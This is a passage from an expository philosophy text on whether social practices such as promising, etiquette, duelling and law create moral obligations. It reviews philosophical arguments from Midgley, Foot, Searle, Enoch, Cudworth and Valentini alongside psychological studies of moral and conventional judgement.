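The comparison with duelling makes promising look like something people could give up. In *The Game Game*, the British philosopher Mary Midgley (1974) argues that promising is "a condition of having institutions" rather than an institution itself, and she thinks it misleading to call it a game. We can drop one game for another, such as poker for bezique, and leave everything around it as it was, but she questions what would be left if we dropped promising. Hare had remarked that in a society where nobody believed in keeping promises, "promise" would be a mere noise, except to anthropologists. Midgley replies that the anthropologists would themselves depend on promises for their pay and their passage by ship. British banknotes carry a promise to pay, and even agreeing to play cricket usually means undertaking not to fall asleep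 in the outfield or storm off when bowled.

She finds Hare's story about the invention of promising equally hard to believe. The people in it have a general word for obligation but have never bound themselves by speaking. But the first meaning the Shorter Oxford Dictionary gives for "obligation" is binding oneself by oath, promise or contract. People who hunt together need to be able to agree that one will drive the antelope into the valley while another waits under a tree, and they will mind if the one waiting goes off to sleep.

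The closest example Midgley could find of a society without promises was Ruth Benedict's description of the Dobu, who supposedly admired treachery. But one of the Dobu admitted that if he cheated for long, no one would trust him in an exchange again. Such treachery works only where people still make agreements and mostly rely on them. Midgley says the same of Hare's Machiavellian politician.

Midgley is somewhat unfair to Hare when she presents him as leaving promising to a decision without reasons. Hare thought that people normally ought to keep their promises, because breaking one is a serious kind of deception and he would not want to be deceived in that way. But she is surely right that promising matters more than duelling. Britain gave up duelling without much trouble, but it could not give up promising in the same way.

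But Searle's argument depends on whether someone can understand that Jones promised and still deny that he ought to pay. This may be possible even if no society could survive without promising. People have good reason to want the practice, and perhaps to support it, because they need it, but a further moral premise is required to get from that need to what Jones owes Smith in this case. Midgley's argument does show that someone who rejects promising altogether has far more to explain than someone who rejects duels.

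### Etiquette and the club secretary

What the rules of chess require of Anand does not depend on what he wants, so independence from a person's wants can't be what makes an ought moral. The British philosopher Philippa Foot made this point about etiquette in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). If I tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, and then learn that he is not going where I thought, I have to withdraw the advice. Kant called such advice a hypothetical imperative, because it depends on what the person wants, and contrasted it with the categorical imperatives of morality. But the rules of etiquette don't depend on what people want either. Etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person invitation, even from someone who considers the rule nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room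 doesn't take it back on hearing that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him.

Defenders of Kant would say that moral requirements, unlike the rules of etiquette, give everyone a reason to act. Foot's *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* asks them to prove this and presents a dilemma. Either people can create reasons just by making up silly rules and stating them with a "should" that ignores everyone's desires, or a "should" of that kind does not necessarily give reasons. In the second case, someone has to explain why the moral "should" does.

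Foot suspected that morality feels inescapable largely because people teach it so strictly. Someone can feel as if he is falling without believing he is moving downwards, and he can similarly feel that he *has* to do what morality requires. According to Foot, a man who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She did not think this made morality unimportant. People who care about others, or about justice, have reasons to act morally that come from what they care about, and they will often sacrifice a great deal for it, which hardly anyone would do for etiquette.

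Foot did not keep to this view, and Voorhoeve describes how her position on the rationality of acting morally changed over her career. In a passage quoted in *Furthering Philippa Foot*, a discussion on The Philosophy Forum, she says that she had "made a rotten job" of explaining why it is rational to follow morality but not duelling rules or silly rules of etiquette. Her new answer was that human beings can't get on without teaching and following morality. This is close to what Midgley says about promising, and it too explains why people need a practice better than it explains why a particular person must comply on a given occasion.

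### Speaking from someone else's point of view

People often say what someone ought to do without either endorsing a principle or reporting that a group holds it, the two options Hare gave the speaker. Suppose a vegetarian at a party is about to take some soup, and a friend who knows that it contains chicken stock says, "You shouldn't eat that." The friend eats meat himself, so he isn't saying that eating meat is wrong. Nor is he telling her what vegetarians believe, which she already knows. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called such remarks "detached statements", because the speaker doesn't accept the norm himself but talks from the point of view of someone who does. Raz was mainly interested in lawyers, who can tell their clients what they ought to do under the law whether or not they think the law deserves obedience.

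Detached statements help explain why people disagree about Searle's last line. Godwin could have truly and sincerely told Jones, "You ought to pay Smith," in the way the friend warns the vegetarian, and the sentence would not have revealed that he rejected the practice of promising. The difference between this kind of ought and a moral one shows when the listener rejects the practice. If the vegetarian says that she has started eating meat again, her friend has nothing more to say, but Smith will still object if Jones says that he no longer believes in promises.

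### Five practices compared

People often say that nobody can opt out of a moral duty, that breaking one deserves blame, and that a moral duty does not depend on whether some practice is good. The table below applies these ideas to five practices.

| Practice | Can a person opt out? | Does breaking the rules give others a reason for blame? | If the practice is bad, is there still a duty to comply? |
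|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, by not playing or by resigning | For cheating, but hardly for an illegal move made by mistake | No |
| Etiquette | No, the rules also cover people who don't care about them | When it hurts or insults someone | No, beyond a duty not to give needless offence |
| Law | Not while living under it | Usually | Disputed |
| Duelling in 1829 | Not if he was a gentleman | Those who accepted the code thought so | No |
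| Promising | He can avoid making a promise, but cannot withdraw from one on his own | Usually | Disputed |

Being unable to opt out of a practice doesn't make its duties moral. People can opt out of chess but not the other four practices. A gentleman could not opt out of duelling either, yet most people now think he had no moral duty to fight.

Blame is a better guide to whether an ought is moral, as long as we don't count blame that itself belongs to the practice. For example, men who accepted the duelling code would have called Winchilsea a coward for staying away. What an outsider would have reason to blame is more revealing. Someone who hates chess can still object when a player cheats, because the player deceives an opponent who expected a fair game. In such cases the outsider can point to something besides the broken rule, such as a deception, an insult or a danger to other people.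 Owing something to a particular person isn't enough to make an ought moral, since on Gilbert's theory even burglars can owe it to one another to turn up for a burglary.

The two oughts differ most clearly when the practice is bad. The practice-relative ought stays the same, since the duelling code required Winchilsea to apologise or fight however barbaric it was. But if the code was barbaric, the fact that it required this did not by itself give him a moral reason to obey. Philosophers disagree about how far this applies to law. *Mere formalities* (Wodak 2018) quotes the natural law theorist John Finnis, who holds that deeply unjust legal systems can create legal requirements but not what a self-respecting person would call a genuine obligation.

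Promising is the hardest of the five to classify. In a country where people hold the poor to ruinous promises made in desperation, promising could be a bad practice on the whole. A critic could condemn the practice and still think that Jones, who is comfortably off and promised freely, wrongs Smith by keeping money that Smith was counting on. If the critic is right, Jones's duty has some support besides the rules of the practice. Godwin would say that Jones's duty depends entirely on where the five dollars would do the most good. Psychologists have asked people whether various acts would still be wrong if no rule forbade them, but the answers can't settle whether the critic or Godwin is right about Jones.

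The rules of a practice and the facts they apply to determine what participants ought to do within it, but not what they morally ought to do. If someone claims that participants morally ought to follow the rules, we can ask what makes those rules worth following.

### Whether there is a further ought

Even if Jones morally ought to pay, he might still ask, as Foot's villain does, whether he *really* has to do what morality requires. Recent writers discuss this as a question about authoritative normativity. In McPherson and Plunkett's (2024) terminology, chess and etiquette have "generic" or "formal" normativity because they set standards that people can meet or fail to meet, while an "authoritative" or "robust" ought is supposed to settle what to do. *Against Quietist Normative Realism* (McPherson 2010) is an early source for this distinction, and McPherson and Plunkett survey the literature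 since then. They point out that moral facts might not be authoritative in themselves, even if people always authoritatively ought to do what morality requires.

Wodak argues that ordinary speakers draw this distinction, not only philosophers. In an example he takes from Michael Ridge, someone admits that etiquette requires putting the fork in a certain place but asks, "do I really have to put the fork here?" Wodak also cites David Enoch, who compares "legal reason" to "imaginary friend". Someone can have a legal reason to do something without having any reason to do it, just as someone can have an imaginary friend without having a friend.

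Wodak's strongest example is a pimp called Kevin, who badly beat a woman for disobeying him. Kevin knew this was immoral but did it because the rules among pimps required it. Someone who denies that any standard has authority over another can say that Kevin met the pimps' standard and violated the moral one. Wodak thinks this leaves out Kevin's mistake of following the wrong standard.

The opposing view is that there is no ought beyond those of particular standards. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) note that some philosophers deny that there are authoritative facts, while others deny that the idea makes sense. Foot held the second, more radical view. She attached a subscript to each "should", so that "should*m*" belongs to morality and "should*e*" to etiquette. "One ought to be moral" is then trivial if the "ought" is moral. If the "ought" is prudential or belongs to etiquette, the sentence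 relates morality to that other system. She had never met anyone who could explain an "ought" that was "free floating and unsubscripted".

Derek Baker, whom Wodak discusses, adds that a further ought would not help. If honour requires Winchilsea to fight and morality requires him to stay at home, he already has two conflicting oughts. Another ought that agrees with morality would only give him a third, and he could ask why he should follow that one. Stephen Finlay has argued that ordinary moral talk contains no evidence of any special authority. In *Defining Normativity*, he nevertheless thinks that philosophers who use "normative" differently may still be discussing the same subject.

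In *The Authority of Formality*, Jack Woods also reduces the contrast between etiquette and morality. He argues that people have a distinctive kind of reason to be polite because etiquette is important to them, and that they have the same kind of reason to be moral.

Wodak tries to answer the sceptics by explaining what etiquette lacks, without saying what gives a standard authority. He compares the claim that etiquette isn't really normative with the claim that Sherlock Holmes isn't really a detective. Holmes is a detective in the stories, and someone ought to put the fork on the left in the "story" of etiquette. The comparison fits duelling well and gives a clear sense to the claim that an ought is not genuine. It doesn't show that morality is different, since a sceptic can ask why morality is not another story. Wodak deliberately avoids that question because he is defending only the possibility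 that some standard has authority.

Even if the sceptics are right that there is no further question about whether Jones really ought to be moral, Searle's derivation does not establish that he morally ought to pay. On Foot's account, the moral "should" needs the right kind of support from the nature of an act, such as the fact that it deprives innocent people of life or liberty. The rules of promising require Jones to pay because he said certain words in certain circumstances. These are different grounds, and someone who thinks that Jones morally ought to pay still has to connect them.

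## Experiments on how people pass from what is done to what is right

Psychologists have studied how people judge right and wrong from rules and common behaviour, including whether people would still call an act wrong if no rule forbade it.

### What the teacher could allow

Since the 1970s, the psychologist Elliott Turiel and others, including Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana, have tested whether people separate moral rules from conventional ones. An interviewer describes someone breaking a rule, such as a child who pushes another off a swing or talks in class without being called on. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, list the questions that follow:

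- Is the act wrong, and how serious is it?
- Would it be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it?
- Does the rule hold for everyone everywhere, or only here?
- Why is the act wrong?

In the early studies, children said that pushing someone off a swing was serious and would be wrong elsewhere too, whatever the teacher said, because it hurts or is unfair. They considered talking out of turn less serious and thought the teacher could allow it. Researchers later found much the same pattern in toddlers, in adults, in several countries and in children with autism, but not in psychopaths. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, more than 100 studies support the view that preschool children make genuine moral judgements. Three-year-olds say that hitting is wrong even if parents and teachers allow it, but that a child may call a teacher by her first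 name if the teacher agrees. Their behaviour fits these answers. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* cites an experiment in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule, but not a conventional one.

However, the question about the teacher does not always separate the two kinds of rule. In *No Fair!*, about 70% of four-year-olds said that a moral violation would still not be okay if the teacher allowed it, and 64% said the same of a conventional violation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Children may need longer to learn which rules people can change. *Age-Related Differences in Contribution of Rule-Based Thinking toward Moral Evaluations* found that adolescents were more likely than younger children to treat conventional rules as more breakable than moral ones, although the age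 effects were small.

Culture also affects which acts people judge to be morally wrong. Kelly and colleagues cite a study of traditional Arab villages in Israel, where children judged mixed-sex bathing and calling a teacher by his first name much as American children judge hitting. They also cite Jonathan Haidt's finding that poorer people in Brazil and the United States thought it seriously immoral to clean a toilet with the national flag, even in private. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) quote Turiel's definition of the moral domain as judgements of "justice, rights, and welfare", but none of these acts obviously harms anyone or violates anyone's rights.

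Turiel's defenders can answer that people who condemn such acts may believe the acts do harm someone. Royzman and colleagues (2011) report some support for this from their earlier work on spitting at the dinner table and incest between siblings, where seeing harm in these supposedly harmless acts predicted moral condemnation better than negative emotion did. *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students* also supports Turiel. Most of the junior high school students in the study made the expected moral judgements in straightforward cases, but they were more willing to accept hitting back, or keeping money that someone had dropped, when the other person was an antagonist.

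### Whipping a sailor 300 years ago

Kelly and colleagues challenged a claim of Turiel's that earlier critics had left alone, that people treat rules against harm as independent of authority and valid everywhere. They noticed that nearly all the harmful acts in earlier experiments were schoolyard examples, even when the participants were psychopathic murderers in prison. In their own study, 1,635 adults who volunteered online each read one of nine pairs of scenarios and said whether the act was OK.

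In one pair, an officer gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on watch, either on a cargo ship 300 years ago, when nearly everyone approved of whipping, or on an American ship in 2004. Many participants accepted the whipping 300 years ago but not the modern one. Six other pairs varied whether an authority had prohibited the act:

| Act | Said it was OK when not prohibited | Said it was OK when prohibited |
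|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in interrogation training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that many people do not treat rules against harm as independent of authority. They also found that the order of the scenarios affected the answers to most of the pairs, and they admit they don't know how to interpret this.

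The figures refute the claim that harm reliably produces Turiel's moral pattern, but they do not show that most people regard rules against harm as conventions. In four of the six pairs, a majority rejected the act even when nobody had prohibited it, including 85% for abusing the prisoner. Kelly and colleagues overstate the remaining result when they call it "dramatic" that 11% of participants accepted slavery in ancient Greece and Rome while 7% accepted it in the American South, since about nine in ten condemned it in both places.

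Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza published several criticisms of this argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied to them in *On the Morality of Harm*. One weakness of the argument is that the prohibition adds a second possible wrong, because a sergeant who abuses his trainees after the Pentagon has banned it is also disobeying orders. A participant may think that harsh training is justified because it prepares soldiers for capture, and blame the sergeant only for his disobedience. She has not treated cruelty as a matter of convention, because she doesn't think the training is cruel. But if, as this defence of Turiel claims, only harm that people consider unjust produces the moral pattern, we have to know their moral views before we can predict their answers, and we can't use the experiments to explain where those views come from.

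### Hibbles and Glerks

Other experiments test whether participants infer what people should do from what they do. In *So it is, so it shall be*, Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016) introduced children aged 4 to 13 and adults to two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who had different but harmless habits. In one example from the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, a Hibble plays with toys that Glerks usually play with. The children had heard nothing about what Hibbles were supposed to do, but they thought it was bad for a Hibble to behave unlike other Hibbles. This tendency declined with age, and the adults did not share it. When the habit belonged to an individual instead of a group, participants of all ages generally saw nothing wrong with departing from it.

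*Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* found the same tendency in mainland China, this time using differences in musical taste. As *Rethinking Norm Psychology* notes, children explain their disapproval in such cases with remarks like "that's not allowed", so they are not just surprised.

But "wrong" may not express a moral judgement here. *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development* tested 747 children and adults with invented kinds of animals and invented social groups. The children said it was wrong for an animal, too, to behave unlike the rest of its kind. They presumably did not think the animal had broken a promise or a rule it had accepted. They may have been applying a general idea of how members of a kind are supposed to be. If so, the experiments with Hibbles are weaker evidence about obligation than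 they seem.

### Common, approved and right

Adults did not object to unusual Hibbles, but they too connect what is common with what is moral. In 2015 Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas reported that people strongly associate the two concepts, infer each from the other, and confuse them when recalling what they have read. Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) ran nine experiments for *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* and concluded that how common a behaviour is consistently influences how moral people judge it to be, whether the behaviour is selfish or generous. In a Karolinska Institutet press release (2017), Lindström suggested that this influence could explain why moral attitudes change over time.

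Survey data show a similar association outside the laboratory. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses a survey in which more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated how frequent and how justified they considered eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes. People tended to see the behaviours they considered more frequent as more justified. A correlation can't show which belief came first, and someone who cheats on his taxes has a motive to believe both that cheating is justified and that everyone does it.

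In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) asked separately whether other people approve of an act and whether the participant considers it moral. In a pilot and five main studies, 2,671 participants read about acts such as talking in a library, cheating on a test and stealing a colleague's lunch. In the main studies, they rated each act on 100-point scales, answered trivia questions as a distraction, learned that either 20% or 80% of the people in the story were doing it, and then rated it again.

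Being told that 80% rather than 20% of people did something changed participants' beliefs about whether most people would approve of it by 24 to 30 points, but changed their own moral ratings by only 1 to 6 points. In the pooled results, learning that an act was common had no detectable effect on those ratings, while learning that it was rare lowered them slightly. The percentages affected participants' own views less for harmful acts than for breaches of convention. Harmful acts seemed slightly less moral to participants after they learned that many people committed them.

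So these participants mostly inferred that a group approves of something, which is what Searle's anthropologist reports. They only rarely inferred that it is right, which is what Smith claims. Inferring approval is reasonable, since people who do something usually don't think it is terrible. The results are hard to reconcile with Lindström and colleagues' stronger conclusion. One possible reason is that participants already had opinions about stealing lunches, which Deutchman and colleagues mention as a limitation. People may rely more on what is common when they have no view of their own.

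How common something is can't be the only influence on moral views, or minority opinions would never spread. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) tests a rival theory, that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty drive moral change, using 33 issues and survey data from 94 societies.

### Roses on Valentine's Day

Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?*, propose that people pass from "is" to "ought" because of an "inherence bias", a preference for explaining a custom by the features of the things involved in it. Asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, most of us first think of the flowers' beauty and sweet smell. The actual reason has more to do with florists, who needed a flower they could import in bulk in February from places with milder weather. If we explain the custom by the beauty of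 roses, it seems inevitable, and we can easily conclude that people ought to give roses.

They tested this in five studies with 629 adults and children. In the first, 122 adults read factual reports, for example that 94% of Americans eat pizza, and said whether things should be that way. They also rated explanations of other customs, for example that people wear black at funerals because of something about the colour. Those who preferred such explanations were also more likely to think that people should do what they commonly do (a correlation of 0.30), and differences in education, intelligence or political views did not account for this. In the second study, with 112 adults, this preference predicted more favourable judgements of typical behaviour but not of atypical behaviour. A preregistered replication with 168 adults confirmed the main result. The effect did not appear in another study,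 where the typical and atypical behaviours differed less in how common they were.

Two experiments tested whether the explanations cause the judgements:

- Among 267 adults, those who first read strongly worded historical explanations of various customs later gave an average "ought" rating of 5.45 out of 9, against 5.78 for the others.
- Among 48 children aged 4 to 7, the average was 0.66 out of 1 for customs with a historical explanation and 0.74 for customs explained by the nature of the thing. For instance, some children heard that brides wear white because an important queen once did, others that they do so because white is really bright.

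Both effects are in the predicted direction but small. People who had learned that a custom was a historical accident still mostly approved of it, so the inherence bias can explain only part of their approval. Tworek and Cimpian acknowledge that the historical explanations may also have worked partly by making the adults more sceptical of their first thoughts in general. And someone can think it good that Americans eat pizza without thinking that anyone is obliged to eat it.

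*Norms emerge through iterated learning* shows how a prohibition can develop from a plain fact as people pass it on. In one experiment, the first participants read that purple berries were unsafe for Hibbles and summarised this as if they were a Glerk teaching a child. Later participants did the same with earlier participants' summaries. The share who gave Glerks a bare instruction, such as "Don't eat the purple berries", rose from 9% in the first generation to 44% in the fourth. These instructions left out the reason for avoiding the berries and applied to Glerks, although the original warning was about Hibbles.

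### Explaining an inference and justifying it

Tworek and Cimpian do not claim that the inference they study is valid. They point out that slavery and child labour have been common throughout history, and that nobody should conclude from this that people ought to practise them. But showing that an inference comes from a bias does not show that its conclusion is false. One of Lewis's two drivers may suppose that the right-hand side is somehow naturally correct, but her wish not to crash still gives her a good reason to keep right when others do. A psychological explanation of why she feels she *must* keep right does not address that reason.

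The same applies to the experiments in Turiel's tradition. Even if every child on earth said that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher allowed, we could not infer that hitting is wrong unless we also assumed that children are good judges of such things, and nobody could establish that by counting their answers.

The experiments also bear only indirectly on Searle's argument, because the argument does not depend on how many people keep their promises. Kelly and colleagues give breaking promises as a typical example of what moral rules prohibit, but none of their nine pairs involves a promise. Researchers could test the argument more closely by asking people whether Jones should still pay if, after he gave his word, everyone else had agreed to abolish promising. The answers could matter to Searle's claim that promises bind by definition, because that claim is partly about how competent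 speakers use the word "promise". If many competent speakers said that Jones had promised but had no obligation at all, Searle would have to explain why they were misusing the word.

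## Moral principles that could make a practice binding

Pigden spells out a single premise that could connect the rules of promising with morality: if a person ought to do something according to those rules, then that person morally ought to do it. With this premise, we can validly deduce from Jones's promise that he has a moral duty to keep it, as long as nothing under the rules cancels or outweighs his obligation. But the argument no longer goes from "is" to "ought", because the premise is itself a moral principle.

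The premise is false if we extend it to every practice. The duelling code required Winchilsea to apologise or fight, and the rules of slaveholding societies required people to return fugitives to their owners. Restricting the premise to promising avoids these cases but doesn't explain why promising deserves such a premise and duelling doesn't. Valentini (2024) takes up the general question in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, looking for a valid moral principle that explains when and why an accepted norm makes the acts it requires morally obligatory.

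### The price of milk

When a grocer raises the price of milk, she gives her customers a new reason to buy less of it. Enoch, in *Reason-Giving and the Law*, argues that she creates this reason only in a limited sense. Her customers already had a reason to save money, and perhaps a conditional reason to buy less milk if the price went up. The grocer merely made the condition true, which Enoch calls "triggering" a reason. Similarly, a pedestrian who steps into the road gives a driver a reason to stop, but only because the driver already had a reason to stop if someone started crossing.

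A review of Enoch's work, published in the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell, points out that triggering does not cross the gap between "is" and "ought", because the new fact is only one premise. The other is an "ought" that already applied, for example that people should never spend so much that they cannot pay the rent.

Requests seem to do more than trigger reasons people already have. If Enoch asks a colleague to read his mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't interest her, she then has a reason to read it, and the reason seems to come from him. He thinks that this is still triggering, because she already had a reason to do what he asks, within limits. Requests are special because the speaker intends to give the listener a reason, and intends that reason to depend on the listener recognising this intention. If Enoch's colleague reads the draft only to please the head of department,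 who overheard them, his request has not worked as he intended.

A person can have these intentions without having any authority. In an example Enoch takes from David Estlund, a brutal dictator's young son gives someone an order, and the dictator will hurt innocent people if that person disobeys. The person ought to obey, but only because he already had a reason to prevent such disasters. Rules can affect what people ought to do in the same way. A woman in a slaveholding society might have to pretend to search for a fugitive because the slaveholders would otherwise attack her family. The rule about fugitives affects what she ought to do, even though it has no authority over her.

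Enoch holds that a reason under the law or the rules of promising need not be a genuine reason. On his account, Jones's promise gives Jones a genuine reason to pay only if it triggers one he already had.

### Cudworth on God's commands

Enoch's account raises the question of whether every new duty depends on an older one. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Ralph Cudworth argued that it must, against the view that people ought to do things only because God commands them. Schroeder (2005), in *Cudworth and Normative Explanations*, reconstructs the argument. God's commands oblige people and Schroeder's do not, so God must have an authority that Schroeder lacks. This authority seems to consist in people's obligation to do what God commands. But God could not have created that obligation by commanding people to obey him. If they did not already have the obligation, the command would have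 no effect, and if they did, it would be unnecessary.

The argument seems to apply equally well to a group that adopts a rule requiring everyone to follow its rules. It also seems to refute any theory that explains all obligations in one way, for instance by what would do the most good. Schroeder thinks that so simple an argument could hardly prove so much, and he traces the problem to two meanings of "people ought to do what God commands":

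- Conditional: if God commands someone to do something, that person ought to do it.
- Categorical: there is one thing that everyone already ought to do, which is to obey God.

The conditional claim is enough to explain how God's commands differ from Schroeder's. It could be true even if God had never commanded anything and nobody had any obligations. Cudworth needs the categorical claim, which does not follow from the conditional one.

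Cudworth can reach the categorical claim only by assuming what Schroeder calls the Standard Model of how to explain obligations. On this model, a fact P explains why someone ought to do A only if P makes doing A a way of doing something else, B, which she ought to do, and not just because of P. For example, Rachel's poetry teacher has told her to write every morning about whatever she is thinking about. On Thursday she is thinking about Phil's smile, so she ought to write about it, because that is how she can do her assignment. Richard Price, who took up Cudworth's argument in the eighteenth century, explained promises in this way. He thought that an indifferent act remains indifferent in itself after someone promises to do it, but the promise makes doing it a case of keeping one's word, and keeping one's word was always right.

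Many explanations outside ethics do not follow this pattern. Marcus is north of Chicago because he is in Milwaukee, and this does not depend on his already being north of somewhere else. Being north of Chicago just *is* being in a place that is north of Chicago. Schroeder calls this the Constitutive Model. Someone could similarly hold that having an obligation just *is* having been commanded by God, and then her explanation would not require an earlier obligation to obey. Price objected that if "right" meant only "commanded", it would be absurd to ask whether it is right to obey a command. But Schroeder notes that such arguments are widely thought inconclusive against claims that are not about the meanings of words.

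The Constitutive Model works well for practice-relative oughts. If the rules of chess require Anand to answer the check, he thereby has an obligation under those rules. Enoch allows that legal norms may give legal reasons in the same way. The model is much less plausible for moral oughts. If having a moral duty consisted in being subject to a rule that one's society accepts, people in slaveholding societies would have had a moral duty to return escaped slaves.

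Pigden finds a more promising account of this kind in Hume's *Treatise*. Hume defines a virtue as any quality that gives a suitable spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and he holds that we have an obligation to do something if neglecting it would displease us in a certain way. A suitable spectator takes a general point of view and is not misled by factual errors or false religion. Such spectators approve of keeping promises, and Hume thinks they still do once they know where the practice came from and what it is for. He therefore uses facts about how people feel to derive the moral premise that Searle's argument lacks.

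Pigden replies that Hume's definitions are not true by meaning alone, because even a well-informed spectator could conceivably approve of something that is not a virtue. This defeats the derivation if Hume needed analytic premises, but it leaves open whether moral obligation in fact consists in something about human feelings. That is a large and disputed question about the nature of morality, and nobody can settle it just by examining the practice of promising. Philosophers who want to explain why a particular practice binds people have usually looked for a standing duty instead.

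### Fair play

In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), H. L. A. Hart argued that people who restrict their own liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from theirs. John Rawls added conditions to this duty of fair play in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964). The enterprise must be just, benefit everyone involved and need nearly everyone's cooperation, and the person must have accepted its benefits.

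The principle works well for a village that agrees to use less water in a drought. Someone who secretly waters his garden at night takes advantage of his neighbours, even if he uses too little for anyone to notice. Jones does something similar if he breaks his promise, since he benefits from living among people who trust one another's promises. Liberman (2020) reports that Rawls thought it would be unfair to free-ride on the convention of promising.

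Robert Nozick attacked the principle of fairness in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each adult, including you, a day to run it. You sometimes enjoy the music and stories through your window. Your turn comes after 138 days, and Nozick denies that you have to give up the day, since you never asked for the entertainment.

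Rawls could answer that hearing a broadcast through the window does not amount to accepting it. A. John Simmons later developed this distinction between accepting benefits and merely receiving them. But the distinction weakens the principle where political philosophers most wanted to use it, because few citizens ever really accept benefits such as national defence. George Klosko has argued that receiving a benefit is enough to create a duty if everyone needs it. This seems reasonable, and it explains why Nozick's example is so persuasive, since nobody needs a neighbour's records. It also makes the duty depend on how important the benefits are, which the rules of the scheme do not settle.

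### Expectations and coordination

Smith may have been wronged less because he was treated unfairly than because he had made plans expecting five dollars. On this view, people ought to honour one another's legitimate expectations. Scanlon's principle for promises covers the narrower case in which someone deliberately gives an assurance. Valentini's example is tipping in countries where waiters count on it. She objects that if a waiter knows a certain customer never tips, the customer disappoints no expectation by leaving nothing, although the norm still requires him to tip. It would be odd if people could escape a duty by regularly neglecting it.

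The word "legitimate" raises another problem. Slaveholders confidently expected other people to return fugitives, and some borrowed money relying on that expectation. If an expectation is legitimate whenever an accepted rule supports it, the principle justifies every practice that people rely on. If only a morally acceptable rule can make an expectation legitimate, we have to know which rules are acceptable before we can apply the principle.

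The value of coordination gives people a different reason to follow rules. In Lewis's example of the two drivers, it doesn't matter morally whether everyone keeps left or right, but drivers ought not to endanger one another. Once the others keep right, driving safely means keeping right. Coordination matters for taxes too, because people who agree that everyone should help pay for hospitals still need a way to settle how much each person owes.

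Valentini points out that a driver who ignores a traffic rule on an empty road puts nobody at risk, so the duty not to endanger others gives him no reason to obey it there. She is right, but this is not obviously an objection, since many people would say that a driver with good reason to be certain the road is empty does nothing wrong by going through a red light. A more serious problem is that one person's taxes are too small to make any difference to a hospital. Fair play explains better than coordination why that person should still pay.

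### Consent

Consent explains the duties of a club member who signed the rules, or of an immigrant who took an oath of citizenship. It is a much weaker explanation of the duties of people born into a practice. John Locke held that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory. Hume objected in "Of the Original Contract" that they consent no more than a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

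Hume also saw that consent could not be the source of all such duties. If people ought to obey a government because they have agreed to, we can ask why they ought to keep their agreements, and a further agreement would raise the same question. Cudworth had made a similar argument about God's commands. Consent likewise cannot explain why Jones's promise binds him, since promising is itself a way of consenting.

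People can also consent to terrible rules, but their consent, if it binds them at all, binds them only to do what is morally permissible. Daniel Webster told the United States Senate in 1850 that the Northern states had a duty of honour and conscience to return fugitive slaves, because the Constitution they had agreed to required it. Some in his audience thought the agreement created no such duty, since neither the states nor anyone else could sign away the fugitives' liberty.

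### Respect for other people's commitments

Valentini thinks that the principles about harm, expectations and fair play give weight to facts that often accompany a norm, such as the risk of an accident, but not to the norm itself. She calls the view that these principles are enough "deflationary", and opposes it in her book *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023).

On Valentini's account, a norm exists when enough people in a context publicly believe that a requirement holds and robustly intend it to be a general standard of behaviour. If British people lost this intention whenever they found themselves at the back of a queue, Britain would probably have no queuing norm. Valentini calls such robust intentions "commitments". Her agency-respect principle is that people have a pro tanto obligation to respect one another's commitments if these are authentic and morally permissible and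 doing so is not too burdensome. Someone who breaks a norm fails to respect the commitments of the people who support it.

She does not think every norm meets these conditions. Commitments that result from coercion or brainwashing are not authentic, and she prefers to count a commitment as authentic only if people do not feel alienated from it when they reflect on it. The obligation is stronger when the commitment is more central to people's sense of who they are. *Respect for persons and the moral force of socially constructed norms*, an earlier statement of the view, says more simply that a norm makes moral demands to the extent that people's commitments support it and it does not conflict with morality.

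Valentini says she would feel obliged to take off her shoes before entering a Hindu temple, even if they were new and perfectly clean, out of respect for the people who hold to that norm. She also imagines that, while she is away from her campsite for the day, someone borrows one of her pots, cooks lunch in it, and puts it back clean. He has wronged her, even though he has done no damage. She argues that if property rights depend on convention, we can explain this wrong only by accepting that the convention itself has moral force.

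The temple example is persuasive, but it is a favourable case because, as Klosko stresses in *Political Obligations and Respect for Social Norms*, the worshippers care deeply about the norm and would see breaking it as disrespectful. Hardly anyone feels that way about the deadline for a tax return. The pot example is less persuasive, because a defender of the deflationary view could say that others ought to respect people's interest in controlling what is theirs, and that convention only settles what belongs to whom.

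Other critics question the principle itself. Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts both that people have a fundamental duty to honour one another's convictions and that Valentini has given informative conditions for it. Nieswandt compares these problems to two that Kant faced: why anyone has a duty to value other people's humanity, and how to specify the principle on which a person acts. A queue illustrates the second problem. A man who waves a pregnant woman to the front fails to respect the commitment of the people waiting if they are committed to strict order of arrival, but respects it if they are committed to treating one another considerately.

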